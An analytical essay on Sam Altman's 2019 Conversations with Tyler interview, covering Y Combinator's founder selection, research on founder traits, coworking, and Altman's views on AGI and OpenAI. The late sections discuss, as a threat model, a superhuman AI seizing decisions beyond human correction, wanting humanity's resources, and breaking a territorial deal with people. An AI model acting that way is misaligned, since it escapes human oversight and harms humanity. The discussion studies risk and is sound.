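# Sam Altman's 2019 interview on Conversations with Tyler

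## The interview and Altman's position in January 2019

On 28 January 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman before an audience in San Francisco for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Altman, then 33, was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds very young companies, and co-chairman of OpenAI, a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory. The recording came out on 27 February as episode 61. It runs for 68 minutes and ends with questions from the audience.

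Most of the interview is about founders and how an investor finds them, and only a small part is about AI. ChatGPT's release was still nearly four years away. But Altman was already spending most of his working hours at OpenAI, and less than six weeks after the recording, Y Combinator announced that he was stepping down as its president.

### Cowen and the format

Cowen teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with fellow economist Alex Tabarrok. He asks short questions and changes the subject quickly. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), he moves from universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) to the revival of St. Louis, where Altman grew up, then to nuclear power, fusion, biotechnology, schools, banking, cryptocurrency and the future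 of empty big-box stores.

This approach covers a lot of ground and draws answers that a guest probably hasn't rehearsed, but Cowen rarely stays with a claim long enough to test it. He did press Altman on venture capital, playing the sceptic for several questions in a row. He asked two questions about AI and didn't challenge either answer.

Cowen regularly asks guests about their "production function", an economics term for the relation between inputs and output that he uses to mean whatever makes a person productive. He asked Altman these questions just before the audience's turn, covering his first company, his mistakes at 19, weight lifting, poker, racing cars, regret and handling critics. Cowen also regularly plays a game in which he names a thing and the guest calls it overrated or underrated. He left it out that evening until an audience member asked for it, and then he named Antarctica.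 Altman, who had spent Christmas there, called it underrated. Cowen closed the evening with the American Midwest, which Altman also called underrated.

He also made up a game for the interview, in which he named Peter Parker, Luke Skywalker, James Bond, Harry Potter, the young Napoleon and several others, and asked whether Altman would fund them if they turned up at Y Combinator. Understanding the joke requires some knowledge of how people come to Y Combinator.

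### How Y Combinator worked

Y Combinator, or YC, is a startup accelerator. It invests a small, standard sum in each of a large number of new companies at once, coaches them together for three months, and then introduces them to bigger investors. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham started it in 2005 with Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell. Altman was in the first batch, which had only eight companies. He was in his second year at Stanford and working on Loopt, a location app for mobile phones. He became a part-time partner at YC in 2011, sold Loopt in 2012, and took over from Graham as president in 2014.

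Founders begin with a written application. YC's partners read the applications, invite a fraction of the applicants to a ten-minute interview, and choose whom to fund based on it. Altman told Cowen that perhaps 25,000 companies applied each year and that YC met about 2,000 of them. For the winter 2019 batch alone, Y Combinator (2019) reported that it had more than 12,000 applicants, 30 per cent more than for the previous batch, and funded just over 200 of them, or roughly one in sixty. Altman told Cowen that the interviews "used to be like an hour". Years later, on The Social Radars, a podcast that Livingston co-hosts, he recalled that his own interview in 2005 lasted forty minutes and was mostly brainstorming.

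YC funded two batches of companies a year, giving each company $150,000 in exchange for a share of its stock. The founders moved to the San Francisco Bay Area for the three months but worked in their own rooms, since YC gave them no desks. The whole batch met once a week, and between meetings the founders could take their problems to YC's partners, sometimes in a group with other companies. Each batch ended with Demo Day, when every company pitched to a hall full of investors. The winter 2019 batch had grown so large that YC planned to run two stages in parallel over two days.

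An investor like Y Combinator expects to lose money on many of its companies. In YC's podcast *Sam Altman on Choosing Projects, Creating Value, and Finding Purpose* (November 2018), Altman said he had learned to be badly wrong very often, and that this was fine as long as the size of the successes made up for the failures. By its own count in March 2019, YC had funded 1,900 companies, including Airbnb and Dropbox, with a combined market value of around $150 billion.

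The idea of network effects recurs throughout the interview. A group or product has a network effect when each member or user benefits as more people join. A telephone, for example, is useless to its first owner but becomes more useful as more people get one. On Altman's account, YC should get better as it grows because every batch adds founders who can advise the earlier ones, buy from them or help them out of trouble. He told Cowen that this network effect set YC apart from other venture capital firms more than any special way of spotting talent did.

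### OpenAI before it had a product

OpenAI began in December 2015 with $1 billion in commitments. Fortune (2015) listed Elon Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Altman and Livingston among the donors, with Amazon's cloud computing arm and Infosys as corporate backers. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever ran the research while Greg Brockman ran the technology. OpenAI expected to spend a tiny part of the money in its first few years.

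OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit because they could not see what a company would sell. On The Social Radars, Altman recalled that they had expected to write papers and perhaps release some open-source software. They also worried about how the technology might develop. He called the early OpenAI "a sleepy research lab" and said they would have chosen a different structure had they known how much money and computing power the work would need.

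In its first years, OpenAI was close to being part of the YC family. In his 2016 post *YC Changes*, Altman named it as one of four groups that YC Research, the firm's research arm, was supporting. Another group worked on basic income and another on cities, and both subjects come up in Cowen's questions. Fusion comes up too. Altman had visited every private fusion company he could find and recruited one, Helion, for YC. Much of the time Cowen was asking about Altman's own projects, so the interview is less scattered than it seems.

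Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, cut back his commitment and left the board early in 2018. Fortune (2019) reported OpenAI's explanation that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. In January 2019 Altman was still co-chairman and had no executive title. That March, OpenAI said it had around 100 staff working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety (keeping them in line with human values) and policy. It wrote that it was working on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". OpenAI had no product that an ordinary person could use. In March 2026, Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy reported that it had roughly 4,500 employees.

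OpenAI's stated aim was already artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. In March 2019, VentureBeat reported OpenAI's performance-based definition as a highly autonomous system able to outperform humans at most tasks. With Cowen, Altman spoke of "true, superhuman artificial intelligence", a higher standard because the machine must exceed human ability. It is harder to tell how near he thought AGI was, because he gave no date in either the Cowen interview or the November 2018 podcast. In the podcast, he called AGI as a research goal "very far off and very hard" while explaining why it was difficult to build a laboratory around it. Eleven weeks later, he told Cowen that anyone who shared his view of the timeline would find it hard to think about anything else.

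In the January interview, Altman was introduced and questioned mainly as the head of an investment firm. But when Cowen asked how he measured whether his money and effort at OpenAI were well spent, Altman said in passing, "It is where I spend most of my time now." Y Combinator had recorded its own November podcast at OpenAI's office.

### The departure from Y Combinator

YC announced Altman's change of title in a company news post on 8 March 2019, nine days after the episode's release. People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down* quoted the post: "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC". According to the post, he had already handed his operational duties to other partners and would have more time for OpenAI. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported the same news for Reuters that day.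 Three days later, OpenAI announced a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit, with Altman as chief executive.

The chairmanship did not last in the public record. On 20 May Altman (2019) announced that Geoff Ralston, a YC partner of eight years, would be the new president, and said that he himself would be an adviser. An April 2024 copy of Y Combinator's March post has no line about Altman.

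Accounts of why Altman left YC differ. YC and Altman said in 2019 that he was leaving to concentrate on OpenAI. In November 2023 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to dismiss him. Futurism's *It Is Happening Again* repeated the report. In May 2024 Graham denied that YC had fired Altman. He wrote that he and Livingston had told Altman that YC should find another president if he was going to work at OpenAI full time, and that Altman had agreed.

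Altman gave the audience no hint of any of this in January. He came closest near the end, when Cowen asked how he would reinvent YC again when it needed it. Altman asked whether Cowen meant him or "the next person", and Cowen said, "Whoever it will be." Altman's question may not be significant, since any head of a firm might have asked the same thing.

### What the conversation was about

Cowen asked about thirty questions before he reached OpenAI. They covered venture capital, YC's ambition to grow, the traits of founders, the imaginary applicants and, briefly, the state of American politics. He then asked his two questions about AI, one on OpenAI's purpose and the other on whether people with devices attached to them might outcompete machines. After the second answer, he moved straight to basic income and immigration.

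Altman returned to AI on his own several times, in answers about teaching, the economy and the price of housing. He used the abbreviation "AGI" only twice that night, once after Cowen asked about the financial system and once after Cowen asked about building in the Bay Area. Cowen did not follow up on either remark.

The audience's questions also ranged widely. Of the dozen from the floor and from an iPad, one was directly about AI. The questioner asked what work would be left for humans once machines think better than they do, and Altman gave his longest reflection of the evening on the future of humanity in reply. Someone else asked for his rant against coworking spaces, a physics student from Berkeley asked what physicists should work on instead, and others asked about arrogance, optimism, the basic income trial in Finland and the decline of community in America.

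Cowen's blog post *My Conversation with Sam Altman* shows what he thought worth sharing from the interview, and it contains nothing about AGI. He introduced Altman as "the Sam Altman of Y Combinator and Open AI", listed Harry Potter, Antarctica, Napoleon and the troubles of San Francisco among the topics, and printed three excerpts. In the first, Altman accuses other venture capital firms of ignoring the advice they give, and explains YC's network effect. The third is the exchange about Napoleon, whose sayings made up the best book Altman read in 2018.

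The middle excerpt looks the strangest today. Cowen suggests that technology is in "a slight lull" after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and that no one is sure what the next big thing will be. Altman agrees about the lull but insists that a bigger wave than any before it will come, without saying that it will be AI. Cowen's excerpt ends before Altman's next answer, which names synthetic biology and nuclear fusion as possible sources of the next $100 billion startups.

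Three excerpts on a blog are weak evidence of what the public cared about in February 2019. Cowen chose them for his own readers, many of them interested in economics, and he likes odd details. But the podcast's producers made a similar choice when they put community, coworking and talent in the episode's title. Their summary does mention AGI, alongside Napoleon's underrated skill, nuclear energy and the greatest invention of the Industrial Revolution.

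## How Altman said founders are chosen and communities are built

Cowen first asked what people most often get wrong about venture capital. Altman answered that they take investors for visionaries who know what is coming. In his view, an investor at YC's stage only has to find unusually talented people, back them, and trust them to drift towards good ideas. As a result, almost everything he said about selection concerns people, with very little about judging a product or a market.

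### From 25,000 applications to ten minutes in a room

YC interviewed about 2,000 of its 25,000 applicants a year and rejected the other 92 per cent on the written form alone. Each interview lasted ten minutes. Altman had once thought it might be impossible to judge determination, communication and vision in so short a time. By 2019 he thought five minutes would usually be enough, because the partners had met so many founders and seen what they went on to do. He admitted that it was hard to see a person's rate of improvement in a single meeting, though this was what he most wanted to know.

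He then said that, as far as he knew, YC had never made a big mistake at the interview stage. An accelerator expects many of the companies it picks to fail, so he presumably meant that YC had never interviewed and turned down a founder whose company later became huge.

To check this, YC would have to follow the people it rejected. Altman estimated that the partners had met perhaps 10,000 companies in person, and YC had funded 1,900 by March 2019, which leaves around 8,000 to trace. YC would probably hear about a rejected founder who became famous, but it could easily miss one who later built a good company with a new idea and a new name.

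Altman's description of YC raises a further difficulty. He told Cowen that the fun of YC was making companies happen that otherwise wouldn't. If so, some rejected founders failed because YC rejected them, and their failure would look like proof that the partners had judged well.

Altman was much less confident about the earlier stage, when YC screens applications. Cowen asked how YC would have recognised the singer Aretha Franklin when she was a single teenage mother. Altman said he would fund her for her determination, but that the application process might screen her out before anyone met her. He was sure YC was making a lot of mistakes at this stage, and he wanted to meet all 25,000 companies that applied for ten minutes each.

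Suppose, as an invented example, that 250 of the 25,000 applicants would succeed if YC funded them, and that 150 of these are among the 2,000 whom the partners invite. YC would then miss 100 future successes even if its interviewers made no mistakes. The last two rows of the table assume that the interviewers recognise 80 per cent of the future successes they meet and wrongly accept 5 per cent of the others they interview.

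| | Meet 2,000 | Meet all 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview time | 333 hours | about 4,170 hours |
| Future successes in the room | 150 | 250 |
| Successes accepted, imperfect interview | 120 | 200 |
| Others accepted, imperfect interview | about 93 | about 1,240 |

For a single panel of interviewers working 40 hours a week, the time rises from eight weeks to two years. YC could hire more interviewers, but the last row shows a bigger problem. The imperfect interview would accept about 1,440 companies, when YC was funding roughly 400 a year. Altman believed that meeting everyone would make the error rate "incredibly low". It would reduce the number of good founders YC missed, but the interview would also have to reject weak applicants far more reliably than it does when someone has already screened them.

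### The traits he looked for

Altman thought the most important trait of very successful founders was probably a vision they feel compelled to make real. The second was being what Graham called "relentlessly resourceful", which means getting the thing done no matter what they have to learn or whom they have to convince. He thought communication was underrated, since founders spend so much time persuading people to join. He had also learned to look for people who do extreme sports, because he thought the best founders, like the best athletes, compete mainly with themselves.

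Altman showed the same preferences in a game where Cowen had him judge fictional characters as applicants. He liked Luke Skywalker for leaving his teacher before the teacher thought he was ready. He preferred Batman to Spider-Man because Batman has no superpowers and relies on drive.

Altman was most confident that founders need to be quick and decisive. He said it was very hard to succeed otherwise, though he wasn't sure why. His best guess was that agility is the main advantage a small company has over a large one. When Cowen asked how fast a founder should answer email, Altman said that years earlier he had written a small program to compare how quickly YC's best founders (those running companies worth over a billion dollars) and its bad founders replied to him. He didn't remember the exact data, but recalled a difference of "minutes versus days".

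Altman's finding about email reply speed is memorable, but the evidence for it is weak. He gave no sample size or dates, and he never said whether the emails came before or after the companies succeeded. Slow replies may be a result of failure, since a founder whose company is failing has reasons to put off answering an investor. The founders of YC's biggest companies probably also had closer relationships with Altman. To show that speed predicts success, he would have needed to time the replies in each company's first months and then wait several years.

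Ten years earlier, Altman might have said that raw IQ mattered most in a founder, but by 2019 he thought founders had to be "pretty smart" and that the real outliers stood out in other ways. Some evidence from a very different setting counts against this view. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition and found that ability was one of a few personal characteristics that helped predict how their businesses would do. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the same research showed that scores on a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual puzzles, often predicted about as well on their own as more elaborate methods.

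Both findings could be true. Entrants in an open competition differ widely in reasoning ability, but nearly everyone who reaches a YC interview is probably well above average, and a trait that all the candidates share can't help an interviewer choose between them.

Altman also said that most successful founders come from the upper middle class. He said they very rarely have extremely successful parents, a background of real poverty, or the kind of mind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He called this a sad statement about the world, and later told Cowen that the most important thing a founder can do is "pick your parents well".

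Two of Altman's three comparisons show little, because Fields medallists and tycoons' children are rare in any group. The absence of founders from poor families is more informative, since poverty is common. But he was generalising mainly from founders he had seen, most of whom had already heard of YC, felt able to apply and passed its written screen. His remark about Franklin suggests he knew the screen could be part of the cause.

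### What research says about founders' personalities

The closest match to Altman's list comes from Danilovska, Klados and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics*. They gave a questionnaire to 10,007 people, including 6,142 founders they counted as successful because they had passed set thresholds for funding, revenue or the sale of their company. The others were corporate managers and people hoping to start a company. The successful founders scored much higher than the others on six traits, including "relentless resilience" and "courageous decision-making".

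This support is weaker than it sounds because the study includes no failed founders. Danilovska and colleagues left them out because they reasoned that a failing founder may yet succeed. Founders who failed may therefore have been just as resilient and decisive. The questionnaire also drew on founders' autobiographies and the views of mentors and successful investors, so it tests for qualities that people like Altman already believed in.

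McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, compared more and less successful companies. They estimated founders' personalities from their Twitter accounts and matched them with records of 21,187 start-ups, counting a company as successful if it had been acquired, had acquired another company, or had listed on a stock exchange. Successful founders tended to be more adventurous and energetic, and less modest. McCarthy and colleagues found six personality types among founders, and companies whose teams combined different types did better. Altman mostly described a single person with all the right qualities, although he did say he would fund Q, the inventor in the James Bond films, "with a good cofounder".

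*Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* suggests that the standard personality categories may be too broad for choosing founders. Founders and other people at high-growth firms scored similarly on most of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They differed more in their need for achievement and belief in their own abilities, which are closer to what Altman called drive. The study did not test whether any of these traits predicted a company's success.

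### How well experts pick winners

Altman's doubts about the written stage have good support. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives rated 537 young ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. They could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. Airbnb and Dropbox, two of YC's best-known successes, would fall in the second group. In the Nigerian competition, McKenzie and Sansone found that judges' scores for business plans did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later.

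The best evidence on the mistakes Altman had no way of counting comes from *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025), in which two economists used a small Chicago investment firm's records of the 8,815 companies it considered between 2015 and 2021, including those it rejected. The firm analysed 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024, whether or not the firm had backed it.

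The firm did show some skill. Of the companies it funded, 32 per cent raised more than $10 million, against 15 per cent of those it analysed and turned down. But it turned down about 250 after analysis, so each group contains a little under 40 companies that passed $10 million. Around one in ten of all the companies it had looked at, or several hundred, raised at least that much. Most of those it missed had dropped out before the in-depth analysis, as Altman suspected was happening at YC. A small fund could never have backed them all, and the firm had passed on some for reasons such as location or industry.

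Jang and Kaplan also found that the firm's score for a company's team helped to predict whether it would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise more than $10 million. Scores for the market and the product did better. Altman could reply that the team score mostly measured skills, experience and passion for the business, and barely measured the determination he looked for. Still, he told Cowen that finding talented people was the only thing his firm had to do, and this result makes that hard to accept without better evidence.

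YC has a respectable but fallible record of picking start-ups. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models predict founders' success, counted a start-up as a success if it sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. By that standard, 3.2 per cent of YC's picks succeeded, or six or seven in a batch of 200, compared with 1.9 per cent for the market as a whole and 5.6 per cent for the leading venture firms. The comparison with the leading firms is rough because, as Chen and colleagues point out, investors with strong reputations see different companies. YC's figure also reflects any benefit from its coaching, so it doesn't measure selection alone.

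A hit rate of this kind leaves out everyone an investor turned away, so an investor can score well and still miss nearly all the founders worth funding. In the benchmark, Chen and colleagues had the AI model DeepSeek-V3 choose from a set of founders of whom 9 per cent had succeeded, and 59 per cent of its picks were right. That was the best rate of the nine models, but DeepSeek-V3 found only 3 per cent of the successful founders.

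### The case against coworking spaces

Altman guessed that YC had about 16,000 imitators around the world. He complained that each of them planned to improve on YC by adding free coworking space. YC had left this out on purpose, and he thought that decision set YC apart more than any other.

His main reason was that great ideas are fragile. The best ones sounded bad to him at first, and people care more than they admit about what others think. Four founders working in a private room can keep believing in such an idea. If they share a room, their neighbours laugh at it, and they switch to an idea that sounds plausible but will never matter.

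Altman compared coworking spaces to a band-pass filter, an electronic device that lets through a middle range of frequencies and blocks those above and below it. He accepted that these spaces kill the worst ideas, but they also kill the best ones, which is a poor trade for an investor like YC. YC can lose only the $150,000 it put into a bad company, while one success like Airbnb can pay for hundreds of failures. He also thought the average ambition in these places was very low and that newcomers would sink towards it.

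Altman still praised network effects and wanted founders to gain from knowing one another. He thought YC's weekly batch meetings gave founders enough contact to form a community, while separate rooms gave each company enough distance to develop its own identity. YC also chose its members, whereas a coworking space generally takes whoever pays the rent. His complaint about ambition is about this difference in selection, and would apply much less to a shared office full of YC founders.

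*With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) comes close to testing the filter. Harvard Business School puts first-year students into sections of 80 to 95 who take all their classes together, and it does not try to spread former founders evenly. Using records of 5,897 students, Lerner and Malmendier found that in sections with more former founders, fewer of the other students started companies after graduating. An increase of one standard deviation in former founders, a typical difference between sections, cut the share of other students who started companies by about one percentage point, or more than a quarter.

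The whole drop came from unsuccessful ventures. The effect on successful ones was indistinguishable from zero, so these peers seem to have filtered out bad ideas without deterring good ones. This counts against Altman's theory. He could reply that these peers had started companies themselves and may have been better judges than a room of strangers. He could also reply that the ideas he most feared losing are so rare that a sample of this size might not contain enough of them to show a loss.

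Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied a five-floor technology coworking hub in the United States with 251 start-ups. Companies on a waiting list took offices as space came free, so they had little chance to pick their neighbours. Roche and colleagues tracked which web tools each company used and found that start-ups were more likely to adopt a tool from a neighbour within 20 metres. Beyond that distance, a company on the same floor had no more influence than one on a different floor. Shared kitchens extended the range to about 30 metres.

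The gains were largest between dissimilar companies that went to the building's weekly lunches together. Start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were also the most likely to raise money, but only if they attended the lunches. Weekly meals and separate workspaces are quite close to what YC offered, so the study supports Altman's arrangement better than it supports his rant. It can't settle the question of fragile ideas, because copying a neighbour's web software is very different from giving up a strange plan. Roche and colleagues also left out the ground floor, where individuals rented desks in an open room, the setting Altman had most reason to dislike.

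### San Francisco and St. Louis

Near the end of the interview, an audience member asked about the decline of social ties in America, and Altman said that San Francisco was an awful city for a sense of community. Cowen asked why, and Altman's reply is one of the longest in the transcript.

Altman thought that a city has trouble holding together when one industry dominates it and when it rewards wealth above shared humanity. Technology had made a lot of money in a small area very quickly, he said, and the people who made it had not thought much about the effects on everyone else. He said that no one where he grew up would walk past a person who had collapsed in the street, but that people in San Francisco did so on their way to work.

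He blamed the tech industry for much of this and the city government for much of the rest. For as long as he had lived there, officials had avoided any decision that would anger a vocal minority of voters. The city had unaffordable housing, widespread homelessness and a drug problem, and he had to look out for needles when he took out his rubbish barefoot at night. He wanted a leader with the power to make big changes, even if some residents hated them. He also blamed the weather, since people don't sit outside and talk to passers-by in a city with about four warm nights a year.

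Altman was speaking from experience and made comparisons only with the Midwest, where he grew up, so it is hard to say how much each cause matters. The cold evenings can't explain a decline, because San Francisco has always had them. His first cause is awkward for YC, which brought hundreds of founders a year to the Bay Area to benefit from being near one another. The crowding that made the network valuable also pushed up rents, and Altman told Cowen that these costs might soon outweigh the benefits.

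Cowen asked Altman how he would spend $200 million to help St. Louis. Altman thought the city had lost its momentum and then its talented people. He would put all the money into a venture capital fund, hire good investors to run it, and back promising start-ups that agreed to move to St. Louis. He would bring enough of them to one part of the city at once to form a network like YC's. He called the usual approach, in which a city opens a coworking space with free espresso and colourful couches, "predictably awful".

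Cowen asked whether the companies would get special treatment. Altman said he might give them a higher valuation, so founders would give up less of their company for the same money. This creates a selection problem because the founders most willing to move for better terms may be those with the fewest other offers.

The fund would also need luck. If it put $5 million into each of 40 companies, about one would reach the $500 million mark at YC's hit rate in VCBench, and the chance that none did would be more than one in four. St. Louis could gain a lot from smaller successes, and a single large one would stand out because Jang and Kaplan counted only 14 start-ups in the whole Midwest that had reached a valuation of $1 billion after 2017.

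## What Altman said about AGI, safety and OpenAI's strategy

Cowen's first question about AI was how Altman could tell whether his money and time at OpenAI were well spent, given "the odd sort of event it's directed at preventing". Altman replied that OpenAI was trying more to bring about a good event than to prevent a bad one.

Altman did not answer the question about measurement. A project that only prevents a catastrophe is hard to judge, because success means that nothing happens. A project that builds something can at least be judged by its advances, but Altman named no sign of progress he would look for.

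### The good event and the case for growth

Altman set four conditions for a good outcome. The AI has to be safe, people have to keep their autonomy, they need "a governance system we like", and the benefits have to be shared fairly. One condition can fail while the others hold. For example, an AI that reliably obeyed its owner might never hurt anyone by accident but still leave the owner with all the power.

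Altman then argued from economic growth. He thought sustainable growth was almost always a moral good and that it came from technology. He said AI would produce more growth than all the technology in history so far. Cowen was unlikely to object to the moral claim, because it is close to his own view. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen wants society to maximise sustainable growth for humanity's long-term future while respecting human rights.

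Altman's argument is about how large the benefits would be if AI went well, and has no bearing on how likely that is. Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019), an essay published four days before the interview, discusses how Cowen's ethic should treat such gambles. One of its suggestions is to judge any gamble that could wipe out civilisation by its worst outcome alone, and every other gamble by its average result. Under that rule, the promise of growth would not count until someone had ruled out the catastrophe.

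Economists have since tried to work out how much risk such growth might be worth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a fellow, gives one of his examples. AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, incomes are more than 50 times higher, and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. People for whom every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being would accept this, but they would never switch the AI on if the yearly risk were 2 per cent.

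Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, thought most people were more cautious than that. They measured well-being as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and θ is aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C and well-being can rise without limit. When θ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth adds only a little. Suppose, as an invented example, that people living at ten times subsistence can take a single gamble between a 50-fold rise in consumption and extinction, which counts as zero.

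| Aversion to risk | Well-being now | Well-being after the rise | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 2.30 | 6.21 | 63 per cent |
| θ = 2 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 10 per cent |

The potential gain is the same in both rows, so whether Altman's argument holds depends heavily on how people feel about risk. It also depends on the actual chance of disaster, which he didn't estimate. He might have made a better case by pointing to medical benefits. According to SIEPR, Jones found that if AI also halved death rates, the extinction risk that cautious people would accept rose from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

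### His earlier warnings

Cowen had good reason to think that OpenAI existed to prevent something. In his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought a machine could be dangerous without being evil, because it might not care about people, and most goals it could have would be easier to reach with resources that people are using. He compared this to the way we wash bacteria off our hands without wishing them harm.

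In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted regulators to watch the leading groups, and developers to use computers cut off from any network once their work passed a certain point. A person would have to approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have rules against harming humanity and would do nothing in the world except detect rival systems. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine. He also wrote that AI might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that this was "not the default case".

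A remark from that June is much better known. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reported that Altman told a conference AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) treats this as at least partly a joke, while SIEPR's article describes him as apparently serious. The two blog posts, in which he was clearly serious, are better evidence of what he believed than a line on stage. At the same conference he said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

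By January 2019 Altman's emphasis had changed. He told Cowen that parts of AI were "scary" and had potential downsides, but he moved straight on to the "unbelievable" upside without saying which parts he meant. He did not say that anyone had found the safeguards that were missing in 2015. He may have become more hopeful in four years, and he may also have chosen his words for the audience, because later that evening he said that the technology industry needed to tell more optimistic stories.

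### Chess and the merge

Cowen's second question was whether people with devices attached to them, such as his own glasses or other people's hearing aids, would outcompete AI. Altman answered with the history of computer chess. For a short time after computers began to beat people, the best player was a human and a computer together. The computer proposed perhaps six moves and the human chose one. Then the computers improved, and they began to play worse with a human's help than without it.

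A human partner helps a computer only if he corrects more mistakes than he adds. If the computer's first choice is the best move 70 per cent of the time, and a human choosing from its list finds the best move 80 per cent of the time, the team is stronger than the computer alone. Once the computer reaches 95 per cent, the same human makes the team weaker than the computer alone. Altman expected this to happen in other kinds of thinking too, because biology limits the size of a brain, while engineers can keep building bigger computers with faster connections. He acknowledged that some people might upload their brains and add to them in software.

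Chess has a fixed goal, though, so no human has to define winning. In most work, someone has to decide what the result should be, and a weaker thinker may still be the right person to do that. People might also keep some jobs that machines do better, as long as human workers cost less. Growiec and Prettner expected this to last only for a while once machines could do every task.

Altman's answer in 2019 is hard to reconcile with *The Merge*, which he had written two years before. There he called joining humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

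The essay was about avoiding conflict and the chess answer was about ability, so both could be right. People might merge with AI to share its interests even if the biological part slowed the AI down. But AIs without that handicap would then be stronger than the merged ones, and the rival Altman wanted to avoid would still exist.

Altman doesn't seem to have settled his view of human-AI teams. He told Cowen that they would probably fall behind, but in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, from February 2020, he said his most optimistic hope was a hybrid of humans and AI, far more capable than either alone.

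### Decisions that can be made only once

The chess answer prompted the audience's only direct question about AI, which was what work would be left for humans. "Love, creativity, how we treat each other," Altman said, then added that he didn't know. He described a future in which everyone has to merge with AI or become irrelevant, and guessed that this sounded good to many people in the room and terrifying to 99 per cent of people on Earth.

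Altman was more interested in the fact that people still get to decide how to build the AI. He said they get to decide only once, and gave the example of launching von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. No signal travels faster than light, so a correction sent after a fast probe would arrive very late. If the probe were far enough away, the correction would never arrive, because the universe is expanding.

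The point doesn't depend on the spacecraft. Growiec and Prettner reached a similar conclusion about AI on Earth. They expected that if AI took over the important decisions, people could not regain control of them, so the AI's goals would have to be right on the first critical try.

This is very different from the advice Altman gives founders. Earlier that evening he had told Cowen that most things in life are "two-way doors", meaning that a person can go back, and are less risky than they seem. He also wanted founders to be fast and decisive. These are good habits in a startup, where a failed bet costs the investors some money, but they are dangerous when nobody can undo the decision. Altman didn't say how an AI laboratory should tell whether a decision can be undone.

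Altman was clear that he should not make the choice alone, and said that perhaps humanity as a whole could decide what deal it wanted with AI. For example, he suggested humans might keep Earth and everything within 100 light years, while AI took the rest of the universe. People could then live as they liked, though AI would be smarter than them.

The offer is generous by human standards, since a sphere of that size contains more than 10,000 stars. But the AI might have little reason to keep to it. People honour agreements because a court may punish them, because the other side can retaliate, or because they want to do business again. These reasons would hardly apply to an AI far more capable than humanity. A breach at the edge of the human zone would also go unseen on Earth for 100 years, because light takes that long to arrive. Altman argued in 2015 that almost any goal is easier to reach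 with more resources. If so, the AI would always have some reason to want the human share.

One possible answer is that other AIs would enforce the agreement. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* records that Altman hoped for something like this in 2015. He said that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs could do the same. A critic replied there that it makes no sense to ask who will use a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave oven. Growiec and Prettner doubted that a balance between AIs would last, because software is easy to copy and a small lead could grow until one system dominated. They thought people would do badly even if several AIs stayed evenly matched.

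Otherwise, the AI would keep the deal only if it wanted to. Its builders would have to give it that desire before it became too powerful to correct, which is the same safety problem and can't be solved by a deal.

Altman also left open how humanity as a whole would decide anything. At the 2020 event he suggested an advisory board of people who could represent different groups in the world, but said OpenAI didn't yet have one. Growiec and Prettner thought a few political leaders and heads of AI companies would probably make the choice, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. People in the first row of the table above would then be deciding for people in the second.

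### Sharing the gains

Altman said more about distribution than about his other three conditions, mainly because Cowen asked about basic income. Cowen worried that a country with a universal basic income might close its borders, because voters often hate the idea of immigrants getting money for nothing, and that humanity might end up worse off.

Altman said he sympathized most with this objection, but he would still accept the trade and work hard to increase high-skill immigration. He estimated that only 5 per cent of the founders he wanted were in the United States, and said he would like the other 95 per cent to come.

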